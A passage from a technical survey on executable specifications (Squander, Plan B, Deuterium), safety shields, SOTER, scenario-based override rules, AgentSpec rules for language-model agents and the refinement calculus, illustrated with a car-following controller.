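Squander then turns the objects' fields into relations, which are sets of pairs. If a cell contains 7, for instance, the relation for cell values includes the pair (that cell, 7). A field that the method may change gets two relations, one for its old values and one for its new ones. Each relation has a lower bound, the pairs it must contain, and an upper bound, the pairs it may contain. For a cell that is already filled in, the two bounds are the same.

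A tool called Kodkod translates the formula and the bounds into a problem for the SAT solver. Every pair that is possible but not certain becomes a true-or-false variable, so an empty cell limited to the numbers 1 to 9 contributes nine variables. A programmer can state this limit in the postcondition or the frame condition. Stating it in the frame condition is more efficient because it removes impossible pairs before the search begins.

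If the solver finds a solution, Squander writes the new values into the Java objects, and the program continues with its next ordinary statement, which might print the puzzle. If there are several solutions, the program receives any one of them. If there is none, Squander throws an exception. A car program could catch this exception and brake fully when no acceleration satisfies the inequality.

#### Where the solver was faster

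Milicevic and colleagues compared Squander with textbook algorithms that try partial solutions and backtrack when they reach a dead end. The tasks included finding a path that visits every node of a graph exactly once and placing n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. The table gives times in seconds, and those for the graphs are averages.

| Task | Size | Hand-written code | Squander |
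|---|---|---|---|
| Find a path | 10 nodes | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Find a path | 15 nodes | 215 | 0.31 |
| Find a path | 30 nodes | timed out | 98 |
| Show that no path exists | 14 nodes | 97 | 0.29 |
| Show that no path exists | 40 nodes | timed out | 3.6 |
| Place queens | 28 queens | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| Place queens | 32 queens | 15.9 | 10.3 |
| Place queens | 68 queens | timed out | 269 |

Squander was slower on small problems, where translation took up much of its time, and faster on larger ones. At 35 nodes, it also failed to find a path within the time limit. The results for graphs without a path probably overstate its performance, because each of these graphs contained one node with no connections, which the solver could quickly identify. Specialised algorithms would also be stronger competitors. The queens problem, for example, has a known polynomial-time method, and Milicevic and colleagues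 expect careful hand-written code to be faster than Squander on any problem that such a method can solve.

They also rebuilt a program that plans a student's courses at MIT, choosing from about 300 courses with prerequisites and other rules. Fewer than 30 lines of specification replaced about 1,500 lines of code that the original used to translate between its own data and Kodkod. The new version took just under 5 seconds to find a plan, compared with about 1 second for the original.

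This program had more than 1,900 objects in memory, which was at first too many for Kodkod. Kodkod represents a relation between three things as a table with n³ entries, where n is the number of distinct symbols, and it numbers the entries with a Java integer. At 1,291 symbols, the number of entries exceeds the largest Java integer. Squander avoids this by letting objects share a symbol if their types never occur as alternatives in the same field. If a field can only contain courses, a symbol found there must stand for a course, even if it stands for a semester elsewhere. This allowed Squander to handle almost 2,000 objects, but a single group of more than 1,290 objects that must stay distinct is still too large.

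### Plan B: the specification as a fallback

Running a solver for every call is often too slow, so Hesam Samimi, Ei Darli Aung and Todd Millstein proposed using it only when ordinary code fails. They called the approach Plan B and implemented it in an extension of Java named PBnJ. The details and measurements here come from Samimi's 2013 dissertation, *From Validation to Automated Repair & Beyond with Constraint Solving*.

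Before a method runs, PBnJ copies any data whose old values the postcondition refers to. The ordinary code then runs, and PBnJ checks the result against the postcondition and the invariants. If the check fails or the code crashes, PBnJ discards the result, returns to the copied data and uses Kodkod to search for a state that satisfies the specification. The program then continues from that state, much as a control loop continues with a shield's replacement action. If Kodkod finds no such state within its search limits, PBnJ throws an exception.

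One example is a square-root method that returns a number one too high, such as 4 for an input of 10. The check fails because 16 is greater than 10, so the solver has to find the answer from the specification. The specification requires a non-negative integer whose square is at most 10, and the square of the next integer must be greater than 10. The correct answer is 3, but if the solver's arithmetic wraps around at 8 bits, 27 also satisfies the specification. Samimi typically ran the solver with 8-bit integers, so a fallback needs the same care about overflow as any other executed specification.

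#### Measurements

Samimi tested the fallback on common data structures by leaving out the ordinary code, so that every call went to the solver. One structure was a binary search tree, which stores smaller values to the left of each node and larger values to the right. The table shows the total time in seconds for one call. The solver had a limit of 600 seconds.

| Number of nodes | Insert into tree, any link may change | Insert into tree, affected node specified | Sort a list |
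|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 51 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 40 | timed out | 4.1 | 11 |
| 100 | timed out | 73 | 552 |

An insertion affects only one existing node. Once the specification identified that node, the search took less than 2 seconds even for 100 nodes, and almost all the remaining time went into translating the formula. The programmer has to know the algorithm well enough to specify which nodes are affected, which is harder for a red-black tree because it rearranges itself to stay balanced.

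Samimi also compared Plan B with Juzi, a tool that repairs damaged data by searching for a similar valid state. After a faulty insertion corrupted one node of a 10-node tree, Juzi restored a valid tree in 0.1 seconds. When the tree also had to contain the inserted value, Juzi ran for a minute without finishing, while PBnJ took 1 second, or 0.3 seconds with the affected node specified. A specification that only required a valid tree would be a poor fallback, because the solver could satisfy it with an empty tree.

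A programmer can also use the fallback deliberately for cases that are easy to specify but awkward to program. Samimi added a specification to an interior-design program so that overlapping pieces of furniture move apart while staying close to their old positions. He also used a 35-line partial specification to replace more than 300 lines of Java code for arranging the parts of a window. The solver took about 5 seconds per arrangement. Dividing all screen coordinates by 10 before the search and scaling them back up afterwards reduced this to less than a second, with little visible difference.

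### Deuterium: code that narrows the search

*Unifying Execution of Imperative Generators and Declarative Specifications* (Nie, Parovic and colleagues, 2020) presents Deuterium, a Java framework that combines imperative code with declarative specifications. A programmer can write a generator, which is ordinary code that constructs part of the answer and leaves the rest to a solver.

For example, when a program adds a value to a binary search tree, a short generator builds a balanced tree with the right number of nodes. The solver then only has to assign values to the nodes so that the tree is in order and contains the old values and the new one. A faulty generator can't produce an incorrect result, because Deuterium accepts only a final state that satisfies the whole specification. If the generator builds an impossible shape, the solver finds no solution, and the programmer gets an error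 message.

Deuterium can use an improved version of Squander or search directly in the program's memory. The direct search gives every changeable field its first possible value and checks the specification. If the check fails, the search changes the field that the check read most recently and checks again. Fields that the check never read can't have caused the failure, so the search skips them. It also avoids translating the program's data into logic and back.

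Nie and colleagues tested 12 data structures with randomly generated sequences of calls. The table shows the total time in seconds for 1,000 tests on three of them, none of which grew beyond eight objects.

| Data structure | Original Squander | Improved Squander | Improved Squander with generator | Direct search | Direct search with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search tree | 51 | 26 | 27 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
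| Java's TreeMap | 178 | 98 | 98 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Fibonacci heap | 724 | 658 | 584 | over 1,800 | 8.2 |

On structures this small, most of the gain came from the direct search, and generators made little difference to the SAT solver. For the Fibonacci heap, though, the direct search finished in time only with a generator. Generators helped the SAT solver more in a second set of tests with larger structures, where they let it handle sequences 5 to 20 calls longer. In preliminary tests, the SAT solver also scaled better than the direct search to larger structures, so neither method is best for every size.

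The specifications averaged 115 lines per data structure, or 161 with generators, compared with 284 for ordinary implementations. The specifications with generators were only about 11% shorter than ordinary implementations when measured in characters. Nie and colleagues recommend the framework for tasks where speed is not critical, such as prototyping and testing.

#### Solvers for numbers

Kodkod supports only integers, and large ranges of them slow its search. PBnJ can therefore compare fractional numbers for equality but can't calculate with them in a specification. Deuterium's direct search supports fractional numbers. Another option is an SMT solver, which combines SAT solving with specialised methods for areas such as arithmetic. Kaplan, a system for Scala, uses the SMT solver Z3. Samimi notes that such solvers are more efficient for numbers, while Kodkod is better suited to relations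 such as "reachable from this node". The car's inequality uses only real-number arithmetic, so an SMT solver would be the more natural choice.

### The dispute over executable specifications

In 1987, the computer scientist Tony Hoare predicted that the universe would cool to about four kelvin before a computer finished any interesting calculation by executing specifications. In *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, Hayes and Jones (1989) warned against limiting specification languages to what a machine can execute, a concern that faster computers would not remove.

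Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, divides the case against executable specifications into four arguments. The first is that executability limits what a language can express. The second is that running a specification on individual inputs reveals less than proving general properties of it. The third is that programmers may copy the structure of an executable specification, or that it may produce only one of several acceptable results. The fourth is that an implementation is easier to verify against an abstract specification than against another program.

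Fuchs replies that incorrect software is a more serious problem than inexpressive languages. Users can try out an executable specification and find out early whether it describes what they want. He also translates Hayes and Jones' examples into a logic programming language. They had defined the greatest common divisor of two numbers as a common divisor that no other common divisor exceeds, and argued that this definition does not lead directly to a program. Fuchs keeps the definition and has the computer test one candidate after another. His only substantial addition is an upper limit, since a divisor can't exceed the number it divides. For 12 and 18, the program tests the numbers from 1 to 12 and finds 6.

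Another example defines sorting as finding an ordered permutation of the input. Fuchs's version can run this definition directly, but a list of 15 elements has about 1.3 trillion permutations. Rayside and colleagues' prototype used a solver to sort lists of that length in a couple of seconds. Hoare's prediction was therefore too pessimistic, although ordinary sorting code is still far faster.

The later systems support Hayes and Jones's argument about expressiveness. Squander and PBnJ search only finite ranges, and programmers often have to adjust a specification to make the search practical. The car's mixed program, for example, has to use the envelope's inequality instead of "the gap stays positive forever".

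The square-root experiment supports Fuchs on validation. Running the specification immediately revealed that 27 was an acceptable answer on the machine, which a proof about natural numbers would not have shown. Still, the first run could have returned 3 and hidden the problem. Kodkod can also list every solution for a given input, and for 10 the list would have contained all sixty.

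## Shields and mixed programs compared

In both Plan B and a post-posed shield, an unverified component produces a result, a check compares it with a specification, and a replacement takes the result's place if the check fails. An engineer can therefore write a shielded controller as a mixed program, with a neural network in place of Plan B's hand-written method.

### A shielded car as a mixed program

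In each half-second cycle, the program reads the gap p and the closing speed v and asks the network for an acceleration n. As before, the control envelope permits an acceleration a if −5 ≤ a ≤ 2 and

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/10 < p.

The table sets each line of the program beside the matching step of Plan B.

| Line | Shielded car | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read p and v | Copy the data that the postcondition refers to |
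| 2 | n ← network(p, v) | Run the hand-written code |
| 3 | If the envelope permits n, set a ← n | Check the result and keep it if it passes |
| 4 | Otherwise a : [v²/10 < p, the envelope permits a, and a is as near to n as possible] | Otherwise discard the result and have a solver execute the specification |
| 5 | Send a to the actuators for half a second | Continue with the next statement |

At p = 16 and v = 10, a proposal of 0 passes the check in line 3 and reaches the actuators unchanged. A proposal of +2 fails because it needs a gap of 17.35 m, so line 4 runs and returns about 0.87.

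Plan B copies data in advance because faulty code may damage the data before failing. The network only returns a number, so the car's program has nothing to restore. But the program must finish the check before line 5, because it cannot undo half a second of driving.

Line 4 also requires minimising a quantity, which PBnJ, the language of Plan B, cannot express. The solver behind PBnJ can do this, but Samimi lists it among the features the language still lacks. His furniture program instead keeps each piece near its old position with an ordinary condition, which limits the move to half the piece's width in one direction and half its depth in the other. A fixed limit like this could leave the car without a solution. If line 4 required an acceleration within 1 m/s² of the proposal, a proposal of +2 would leave only values from +1 upwards, and the envelope permits none of them at p = 16.

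Kaplan, a Scala system that uses an SMT solver, does let programmers state a preference. *Angelic Execution* (Torlak, 2018) shows a Kaplan program that lists the first ten primes by asking for numbers that satisfy a definition of primality, smallest first. A car program could minimise the distance between a and n in the same way, but the engineer would have to add a small margin or round accelerations to a grid, because the envelope uses a strict inequality. At p = 16 it permits 0.87, 0.871 and 0.8719, but there is no largest permitted value for the solver to find.

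### Why checking one step is not enough

The program is only as safe as the postcondition in line 4. A programmer who started from the requirement that the cars never touch might write a simpler one:

a : [p > 0, −5 ≤ a ≤ 2 and vT + aT²/2 < p].

This condition requires only that the cars have not collided by the end of the cycle. At p = 16 and v = 10, +2 satisfies it and leaves a gap of 10.75 m and a closing speed of 11 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 12.1 m, so the car can no longer avoid the crash, even though it has satisfied every condition in the program. The table shows what happens if the check in line 3 uses the same condition and the network proposes +2 in every cycle.

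| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Accepted by the one-step condition | Permitted by the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 10 | 10.0 | −5 to +2 | −5 to 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 10.75 | 11 | 12.1 | −5 to +2 | none |
| 1.0 | 5.00 | 12 | 14.4 | none | none |

In the first two cycles, the proposal passes the check, so the solver does not run. At 1.0 s, the solver runs and finds no solution. If the car then brakes fully, it hits the car ahead less than half a second later, with a closing speed of 9.7 m/s. Full braking from 0.5 s would have reduced that speed to 3.7 m/s.

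The programmer could extend the condition to require that some sequence of accelerations avoid a collision for the next k cycles. After one cycle at +2, full braking reduces the gap to 5.88 m, then to 2.25 m, and then to less than zero. The condition therefore rejects +2 only if k is at least 4. From a closing speed of 30 m/s, braking takes 12 cycles, so k would have to be much larger. For any k, a fast enough car can reach a state in which a collision is unavoidable but more than k cycles away.

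Alshiekh and colleagues make a similar point about a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any abnormal condition appears. Their shield synthesis accounts for this need to act early.

Adding the invariant to the postcondition has the same effect. If p′ and v′ are the gap and the closing speed at the end of the cycle, the postcondition becomes p′ > v′²/10, which is the envelope's inequality in different notation. The solver then needs to check only one step ahead, because the invariant accounts for all later steps.

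Such a condition can be written in the longer form of Morgan's notation, v : [pre, inv, post], where the middle condition must hold both before and after the statement. Rayside and colleagues reproduce his square-root program, in which all three specification statements share the invariant r² ≤ s < q². The programmer has to find this condition, and the interpreter only searches for values that satisfy it. Shield synthesis instead uses a fixpoint computation to derive the condition from the simple requirement and a model of the environment. For a programmer who lacks a formula like the car's, this is probably the most valuable difference between the two methods.

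#### Solving for the rest of the program

Another kind of statement, Robert Floyd's "choose" from 1967, could reject +2 without an invariant because it picks a value that lets the rest of the program finish successfully. Torlak contrasts it with the specification statement, for which the solver has to consider only one postcondition at a time. For "choose", the solver has to reason about the whole program, because the right choice may depend on a much later assertion.

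Suppose a loop chooses an acceleration, drives for one cycle and asserts that p > 0. At p = 16 and v = 10, "choose" would avoid +2 because a later assertion would certainly fail. But a control loop has no fixed end. If the interpreter unrolls the loop into a finite formula, the formula covers only a fixed number of cycles, and the programmer again has to decide how many are enough.

A further difficulty is that the front car may either brake or speed up, and a solver that searches for one successful run can succeed by assuming that the car speeds up. Torlak describes a solver used this way as an angelic oracle. A verifier instead uses the solver as a demonic oracle, searching for an input that makes the program fail.

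A shield must alternate between both kinds of search. It must find an acceleration that, whatever the front car does, keeps the cars apart and leaves another such acceleration available at the next step, and so on indefinitely. Solving the safety game determines which accelerations meet this condition in every state of the model before the car starts.

### Differences in use

The next table compares a shield or filter around a network with a program that executes specification statements.

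| | Shield or filter | Mixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | comes from the learned controller | comes from the solver, or from ordinary code under Plan B |
| Use of the specification | before the system starts, to find the permitted actions, and then as a check in every cycle | whenever execution reaches the statement, and under Plan B as a check after the ordinary code |
| Future steps considered | all that the environment model allows | none beyond the statement, unless the postcondition contains an invariant |
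| Choice among permitted results | a fixed safe action, the controller's highest-ranked safe action, or the nearest one | any solution, unless the language supports preferences |
| No permitted result | impossible in the winning region while the model holds | exception |
| Work for each decision | a table lookup or a small calculation | a search that may take from a fraction of a second to minutes |

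A specification statement requires the programmer to specify more than a shield does, because it has no proposed output to start from. If passengers dislike hard braking, the programmer has to write that into the postcondition, along with energy use and every other aim. A shielded network can learn such aims from its reward, and the shield's specification then has to cover only safety.

Plan B needs a fuller specification than a shield does, even though ordinary code usually produces the result. When the solver replaces the content of a data structure, the program keeps that content, so the specification has to rule out results like an empty tree. A shield's replacement action lasts for only one cycle. Unnecessarily hard braking for half a second is unpleasant, but the network can output a better action in the next cycle.

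#### Choosing among permitted results

At p = 16 and v = 10, a solver that may return any solution could choose full braking in one run and 0.8 in the next. Both keep the invariant true, but over several cycles such choices could make the car brake and accelerate at random.

Shields can also choose actions far from the network's proposal. As Alshiekh and colleagues formally define it, a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary but fixed safe one. It could replace +2 with −5, even if 0 would also be safe. The choice of replacement reflects the network's output only if the network ranks the actions or engineers use a filter that minimises the change.

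#### When nothing satisfies the specification

Inside the winning region, a shield always has an allowed action. PBnJ does not guarantee that a solution exists, and its bounded search may miss one that does. Samimi considers this acceptable for a fallback, because a program that only checked its specifications would have stopped with an exception anyway. He thinks it would be unreasonable in a language that executes specifications as a normal part of the program. A car needs an acceleration in every cycle, so failing to find one is unacceptable even when the solver is only a fallback.

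Exceptions can still help when the environment behaves differently from the model. If the front car suddenly brakes and leaves the follower at p = 9 and v = 10, the precondition v²/10 < p is false. In PBnJ, a method with a false precondition passes an exception to its caller. If the caller has its own postcondition, the exception triggers a second fallback there. The caller's specification could simply require full braking, which would make this fallback similar to the backup controller for a barrier-function filter.

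#### Solving within half a second

Samimi also tried Plan B on an open-source chess program, using a specification to compute the legal moves of a piece. One fallback took two to three seconds. When he replaced the list of all conceivable moves with a shorter list for each type of piece, the time fell to about half a second. Either delay would be tolerable in a chess game but too long for a car that needs a new acceleration every half-second.

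The car's statement is much easier to solve because it contains one unknown and one quadratic inequality. An engineer could replace the solver with the quadratic formula. For harder specifications, the search time can vary greatly between inputs, so the program needs a time limit and a default action, as Black-Box Simplex does.

Searching at run time makes the specification easier to change. A mixed program can use the new version at the next statement, whereas a shield may have to be recomputed over its whole model. But the programmer of a mixed program has to supply an invariant that fits the new specification, and for a complicated system this may be harder than recomputing a shield.

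### Declaring a fallback in the programming language

Several systems combine features of the two approaches. In monitor-oriented programming, which Feng Chen and Grigore Roşu introduced in the early 2000s, a programmer writes a property and recovery code, and a tool generates a monitor and inserts it into the program. The recovery code is ordinary code, so the programmer is responsible for what it does.

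*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds the Simplex architecture into a programming language for robots. A SOTER program consists of processes that run at fixed intervals and exchange messages. To guard against an untrusted controller, the programmer declares a module containing that controller, a safe controller, a checking period Δ and two functions that determine when to switch controllers. The compiler generates the decision module and translates the program into C code. SOTER therefore resembles a mixed program in form, but it doesn't run a solver to find a replacement action.

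The decision module compares the state with two sets. The larger one, φ_safe, contains the safe states, and the smaller one, φ_safer, contains the states in which the untrusted controller may take over again. The safety proof relies on three conditions:

- Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds.
- The safe controller, starting anywhere in φ_safe, keeps the system in φ_safe forever.
- From any state in φ_safer, the system stays in φ_safe for 2Δ seconds, whatever the untrusted controller does.

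The second condition rules out the one-step mistake. For the car, φ_safe can be p > v²/10 but not merely "the gap is positive". SOTER makes the invariant an explicit part of the design, but the programmer still has to find it. For their drone, Desai and colleagues used existing tools that compute which states a system can reach.

Every Δ seconds, the decision module checks whether any possible commands could take the system outside φ_safe within 2Δ. If so, it switches to the safe controller. Checking two periods ahead gives the safe controller time to run at least once before the system can leave φ_safe.

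This test does not depend on what the untrusted controller proposes. With Δ = 0.5 s, the worst case is that the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this reduces the gap by 11 m, and the car then needs 14.4 m to brake, so SOTER would start braking whenever the gap was 25.4 m or less. The program that checks each proposal allows the car to hold its speed at a gap of 16 m. SOTER requires a longer gap, but the only information it needs about the untrusted controller is the range of its commands.

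Desai and colleagues also require the safe controller to eventually bring the system into φ_safer, a condition that concerns performance, not safety. For the car, stopping the gap from shrinking may not be enough. At a closing speed of zero, one second at +2 followed by braking uses 1.4 m, so a safe controller that kept the gap at 1 m would never hand back control. It has to let the follower drop back.

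#### Results with a surveillance drone

Desai and colleagues tested their approach on a drone that patrolled a simulated city. One module protected its route planner, another protected its flight controller, and a third made it land before the battery ran out. They prove that if modules send their outputs to different message channels and each preserves its own invariant, the combined system preserves every invariant. They leave open how to coordinate modules when a switch in one requires a switch in another.

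In one experiment, the drone flew a course of four points. With the untrusted controller alone, it took an average of 10 s but could collide with obstacles. It took an average of 24 s with the safe controller alone and 14 s with SOTER switching between the two.

In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,500 km in 104 hours of simulation. Safe controllers took over 109 times, each time avoiding a potential failure. The untrusted controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. The drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In all these cases, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer had not run the safe controller in time.

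The proof assumes that every process runs on schedule, so the crashes do not contradict it. But they show that a correct switching rule can fail on an ordinary operating system, even in a simplified world with stationary obstacles and no wind. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is designed to run tasks by fixed deadlines, would prevent such crashes, but they left testing this for later.

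Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues later implemented the framework on the Robot Operating System, a common platform for robot software (*SOTER on ROS*, 2020). They used several protective modules in simulations of multiple robots on patrol.

### Override rules around a network

Developers often protect a network with override rules, short pieces of code that change its output in particular situations. DeepRM, a network that assigns computing resources to waiting jobs, sometimes selects a job that doesn't exist, so its developers added code that replaces this choice with "pass", which assigns nothing. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, argues that such code becomes hard to understand as rules accumulate, especially when several apply at once.

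Katz instead writes each rule as a scenario, a small program that describes one aspect of the system's behaviour. Scenarios can request events, wait for them or block them. A central mechanism repeatedly selects an event that some scenario requests and none blocks. The network becomes a scenario that requests all its possible outputs. After the other scenarios have blocked some of them, the mechanism runs the network and selects the remaining output with the highest score.

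For DeepRM, a scenario blocks the output for every empty place in the queue. If the network's highest-ranked output is for an empty place, the second-highest is used instead, which may be for a real job. Under the original rule, DeepRM would have passed and wasted the turn.

Scenarios can also encourage progress. Custard, a network that chooses how fast to send data over the internet, might keep the same rate forever without trying a higher one. After the inputs and outputs have stayed the same for ten rounds, Katz's rule blocks the previous output once. Custard then has to choose a different rate, though not necessarily a higher one.

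If the scenarios block every output, the program stops. This can happen even when each rule makes sense on its own. Suppose the car can choose −5, 0 or +2, and is closing at 10 m/s with a gap of 10.5 m. A rule based on the envelope blocks 0 and +2. A second rule for comfort might block full braking at gaps above 10 m, which would leave no output.

Katz recommends running a verification tool after adding each rule to check that no sequence of inputs can cause such a deadlock. A control envelope must also be free of deadlocks. The check covers conflicts between rules, but rules that never conflict could still allow +2 at p = 16. To exclude that action, a rule has to account for the braking distance.

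An extension makes scenarios more like specification statements. One scenario might request an integer of at least 5, while another blocks integers of 7 or more. A constraint solver then finds a value that satisfies both, either 5 or 6. Each scenario in effect contributes part of the postcondition, so a developer can add a constraint without editing the existing scenarios. Katz implemented rules for DeepRM and Custard but reports no measurements of how they affected safety or performance.

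#### Rules for agents based on language models

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents in which a large language model plans actions such as running code or transferring money. A rule in its language names a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, a rule can check before a bank transfer whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. The other responses are to stop the action, carry out a predefined one, or have a language model examine the situation and decide what to do next.

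These responses offer different levels of assurance. A predefined action, such as full braking, can be a proven fallback. Asking a language model returns the decision to a learned component, so the outcome depends on that model unless another rule checks its answer. Asking the user works for a bank transfer but is too slow for a car that must react within half a second.

In the team's tests, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents, all hazardous actions in ten categories of tasks for simulated robots, and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios. Checking the rules took milliseconds. These results cover selected hazards and provide little evidence about hazards that no rule describes.

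Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. In the robot tasks, about 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed about 29% of the hazardous actions. The generated driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. An organisation relying on generated rules would therefore still need someone to look for missing ones.

AgentSpec evaluates the actions so far and the next planned action, so a rule can repeat the one-step mistake. One of its example conditions tests whether an obstacle is within a given distance. Suppose a rule makes the car brake when the gap is 10 m or less. At p = 16 and v = 10, the rule allows +2. Half a second later, the gap is 10.75 m, so the rule still doesn't make the car brake, although the collision is already unavoidable.

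A threshold of 17.35 m would prevent this at a closing speed of 10 m/s, but at 20 m/s the car needs 54.35 m before it can safely accelerate at +2 for one cycle, so the condition has to include speed. If the rule's author uses the envelope's inequality as the condition and full braking as the response, the rule protects the car as well as a shield would. An agent that edits files or transfers money has no equations of motion from which to derive such a condition, so the author has to judge which harmless-looking actions could lead to trouble later.

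## What refinement from a specification requires

The refinement calculus gives programmers laws for replacing specification statements with ordinary code, so the finished program needs no solver. Nobody derives a trained network this way, but a network can still refine a specification, as correct code does.

### The refinement relation

The calculus builds on the weakest precondition, an idea of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. For a program P and a condition R, wp(P, R) describes exactly the states from which P is certain to finish with R true. For an assignment, it is R with the new value filled in. Suppose the car's program is a := 0, which holds the speed, and R is "the envelope permits a". Putting a = 0 into the envelope's inequality gives

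wp(a := 0, R) = (v/2 + v²/10 < p).

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, holding the speed is therefore acceptable only if the gap exceeds 15 m.

*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) defines program Q as refining program P, written P ⊑ Q, if wp(P, R) implies wp(Q, R) for every condition R. Anyone who could rely on P for some purpose can then rely on Q for the same purpose.

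In one example, P may halve x if x is even and may divide x by 3 if x is a multiple of 3. If neither holds, P guarantees nothing. Q halves even numbers and divides odd numbers by 3, dropping the remainder. For x = 6, P can return 3 or 2, while Q always returns 3. For x = 7, P may crash, while Q returns 2. Q refines P because it only removes a choice and adds a result where P guaranteed none.

For a specification statement, wp(w : [pre, post], R) is true if pre holds and every value of w that satisfies post also satisfies R. Morgan and colleagues prove from this that a program refines w : [pre, post] exactly when pre implies wp(program, post) and the program changes only w. For the car, a := −5 refines the statement

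a : [p > v²/10, the envelope permits a],

since full braking is permitted in every state that satisfies the invariant. The program a := 0 does not refine it, because it fails at p = 11 and v = 10.

### Laws for replacing a specification

Proving each replacement from the definition would be tedious, so the calculus supplies laws. In the table, G is a test, and var, called the variant, is a whole number that decreases with every pass through a loop.

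| Law | Before | After | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the precondition | w : [pre, post] | w : [pre′, post] | pre implies pre′ |
| Strengthen the postcondition | w : [pre, post] | w : [pre, post′] | post′ implies post whenever pre held at the start |
| Introduce an assignment | w : [pre, post] | w := E | pre implies post with E in place of w |
| Introduce a sequence | w : [pre, post] | w : [pre, mid]; w : [mid, post] | none |
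| Split into cases | w : [pre, post] | if G then w : [pre and G, post] else w : [pre and not G, post] | none |
| Introduce a loop | w : [inv, inv and not G] | while G do w : [inv and G, inv and 0 ≤ var < its old value] | none |

The loop law needs no separate proof that the loop stops, because the new specification for the loop's body already requires each iteration to decrease the variant without making it negative.

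A refinement step can follow the laws and still produce a specification that no code can meet. Suppose an engineer adds the comfort limit a ≥ −3 to the car's postcondition. This is a valid strengthening, but at p = 11 and v = 10, braking at 3 m/s² for one cycle needs a gap of 11.85 m, so no acceleration satisfies the new specification. Morgan and colleagues call such a specification a miracle. No executable program refines it, so an engineer who strengthens a specification too far will be unable to derive code from it, but will not derive incorrect code.

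The calculus also depends on monotonicity, which means that if Q refines P, then replacing P with Q inside a larger program yields a refinement of that program. A programmer can therefore work on one statement without repeating the proof of everything around it.

### Deriving the integer square root

Morgan's *Programming from Specifications* derives a program for the integer square root of s. The letter I stands for the invariant r² ≤ s < q².

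| Step | What changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r := √s rounded down becomes r : [true, r² ≤ s < (r + 1)²] | definitions of square root and rounding |
| 2 | The postcondition becomes "I and r + 1 = q" | new variable q, stronger postcondition |
| 3 | The statement becomes q, r : [true, I] followed by q, r : [I, I and r + 1 = q] | sequence |
| 4 | The first part becomes q, r := s + 1, 0 | assignment, since 0 ≤ s < (s + 1)² |
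| 5 | The second part becomes a loop that runs while r + 1 ≠ q | loop, with variant q − r |
| 6 | The loop's body first chooses m with r < m < q, then moves r or q closer to the other | new variable m, sequence |
| 7 | If s < m², the body must lower q, and otherwise it must raise r, keeping I true | case split |
| 8 | The last three specifications become m := (q + r)/2 rounded down, q := m and r := m | assignment |

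After step 7, the program is the mixed program that Rayside and colleagues reproduce, with three specification statements still to replace.

For s = 10, the finished program starts with r = 0 and q = 11. It tries m = 5, whose square is too large, and lowers q to 5. It then raises r to 2 and to 3, and finally lowers q to 4. Now r + 1 = q, so it stops with r = 3.

The laws guarantee a correct result, but the programmer must choose each step. Morgan could have kept only r² ≤ s as the invariant and raised r by one until (r + 1)² exceeded s. For s = 1,000,000, that program would need 1,000 passes, whereas halving the distance between r and q takes about 20. Setting m to r + 1 in step 8 would also be valid but slow. Morgan writes that applying the laws becomes routine with practice, while finding an invariant is a new challenge every time.

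Morgan and colleagues insist that programmers keep the derivation as well as the code. Someone who later corrects a mistake can then see which decisions depended on it.

Software can check the individual steps. *pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) presents a Python tool for Event-B, a method in which programmers describe a system as a set of events and add detail in successive models. For each new model, the tool generates proof obligations, and the SMT solver Z3 tries to prove them. For example, a refined event may occur only when the original event could, and its effect must be one that the original allowed. Cataño verified an integer square root in three successive models, written in 121 lines of Python. The tool could not handle the models for sorting and for reversing an array because they use operations it does not support.

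### Refinement as a relation and as a method

Morgan (1995) describes a development in the calculus as a series of steps linked by a mathematical refinement relation. A network can satisfy this relation without having been developed through such steps.

Whether a network refines a specification depends only on its behaviour, not on its training data or number of layers. *Meanings as programs* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) rebuilds the theory of programming from elementary set theory and defines refinement using the subset relation. For the car, one set contains every pair of a state and an acceleration that the envelope permits in that state. The other pairs each state that satisfies the invariant with the network's output for that state. The network refines the specification if the second set is a subset of the first.

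The method of refinement requires intermediate programs and a reason for each step. Training also produces intermediate programs, since each weight update gives a new network, but these networks do not generally refine one another. An update that reduces the average error on some examples can turn a correct action elsewhere into an unsafe one. A half-trained network also doesn't specify the work still to be done, unlike the mixed program after step 7. Monotonicity doesn't help an engineer replace one layer, because nobody has specified what that layer must compute.

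Code written by a language model can have the missing steps, even though the model is itself trained. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI* (2024) outlines a tool in which a language model chooses a refinement law for the current specification and writes the corresponding code. After several failures, the tool returns to an earlier step and has the model choose another law. Backtracking helps because a valid step can lead to a dead end, as the comfort limit did.

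Absar (2026) reports in *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* that Cai and colleagues have built a code generator around Morgan's laws. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) applies a similar idea to digital circuit design.

With such a tool, the code's correctness need not depend on the model's reliability. If the model proposed m := q in step 8 of the square-root derivation, a checker would reject it, because m must be smaller than q. The training of a car's network has no comparable step that a checker could reject.

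### Why a filtered network refines the envelope

A filter can make the relation hold for a program that contains a network, even if the network alone does not satisfy it. Let E(p, v) be the set of accelerations that the envelope permits at gap p and closing speed v. The specification is

S = a : [p > v²/10, a ∈ E(p, v)].

The controller C first runs the network N and then the filter F:

n := N(p, v); a := F(p, v, n).

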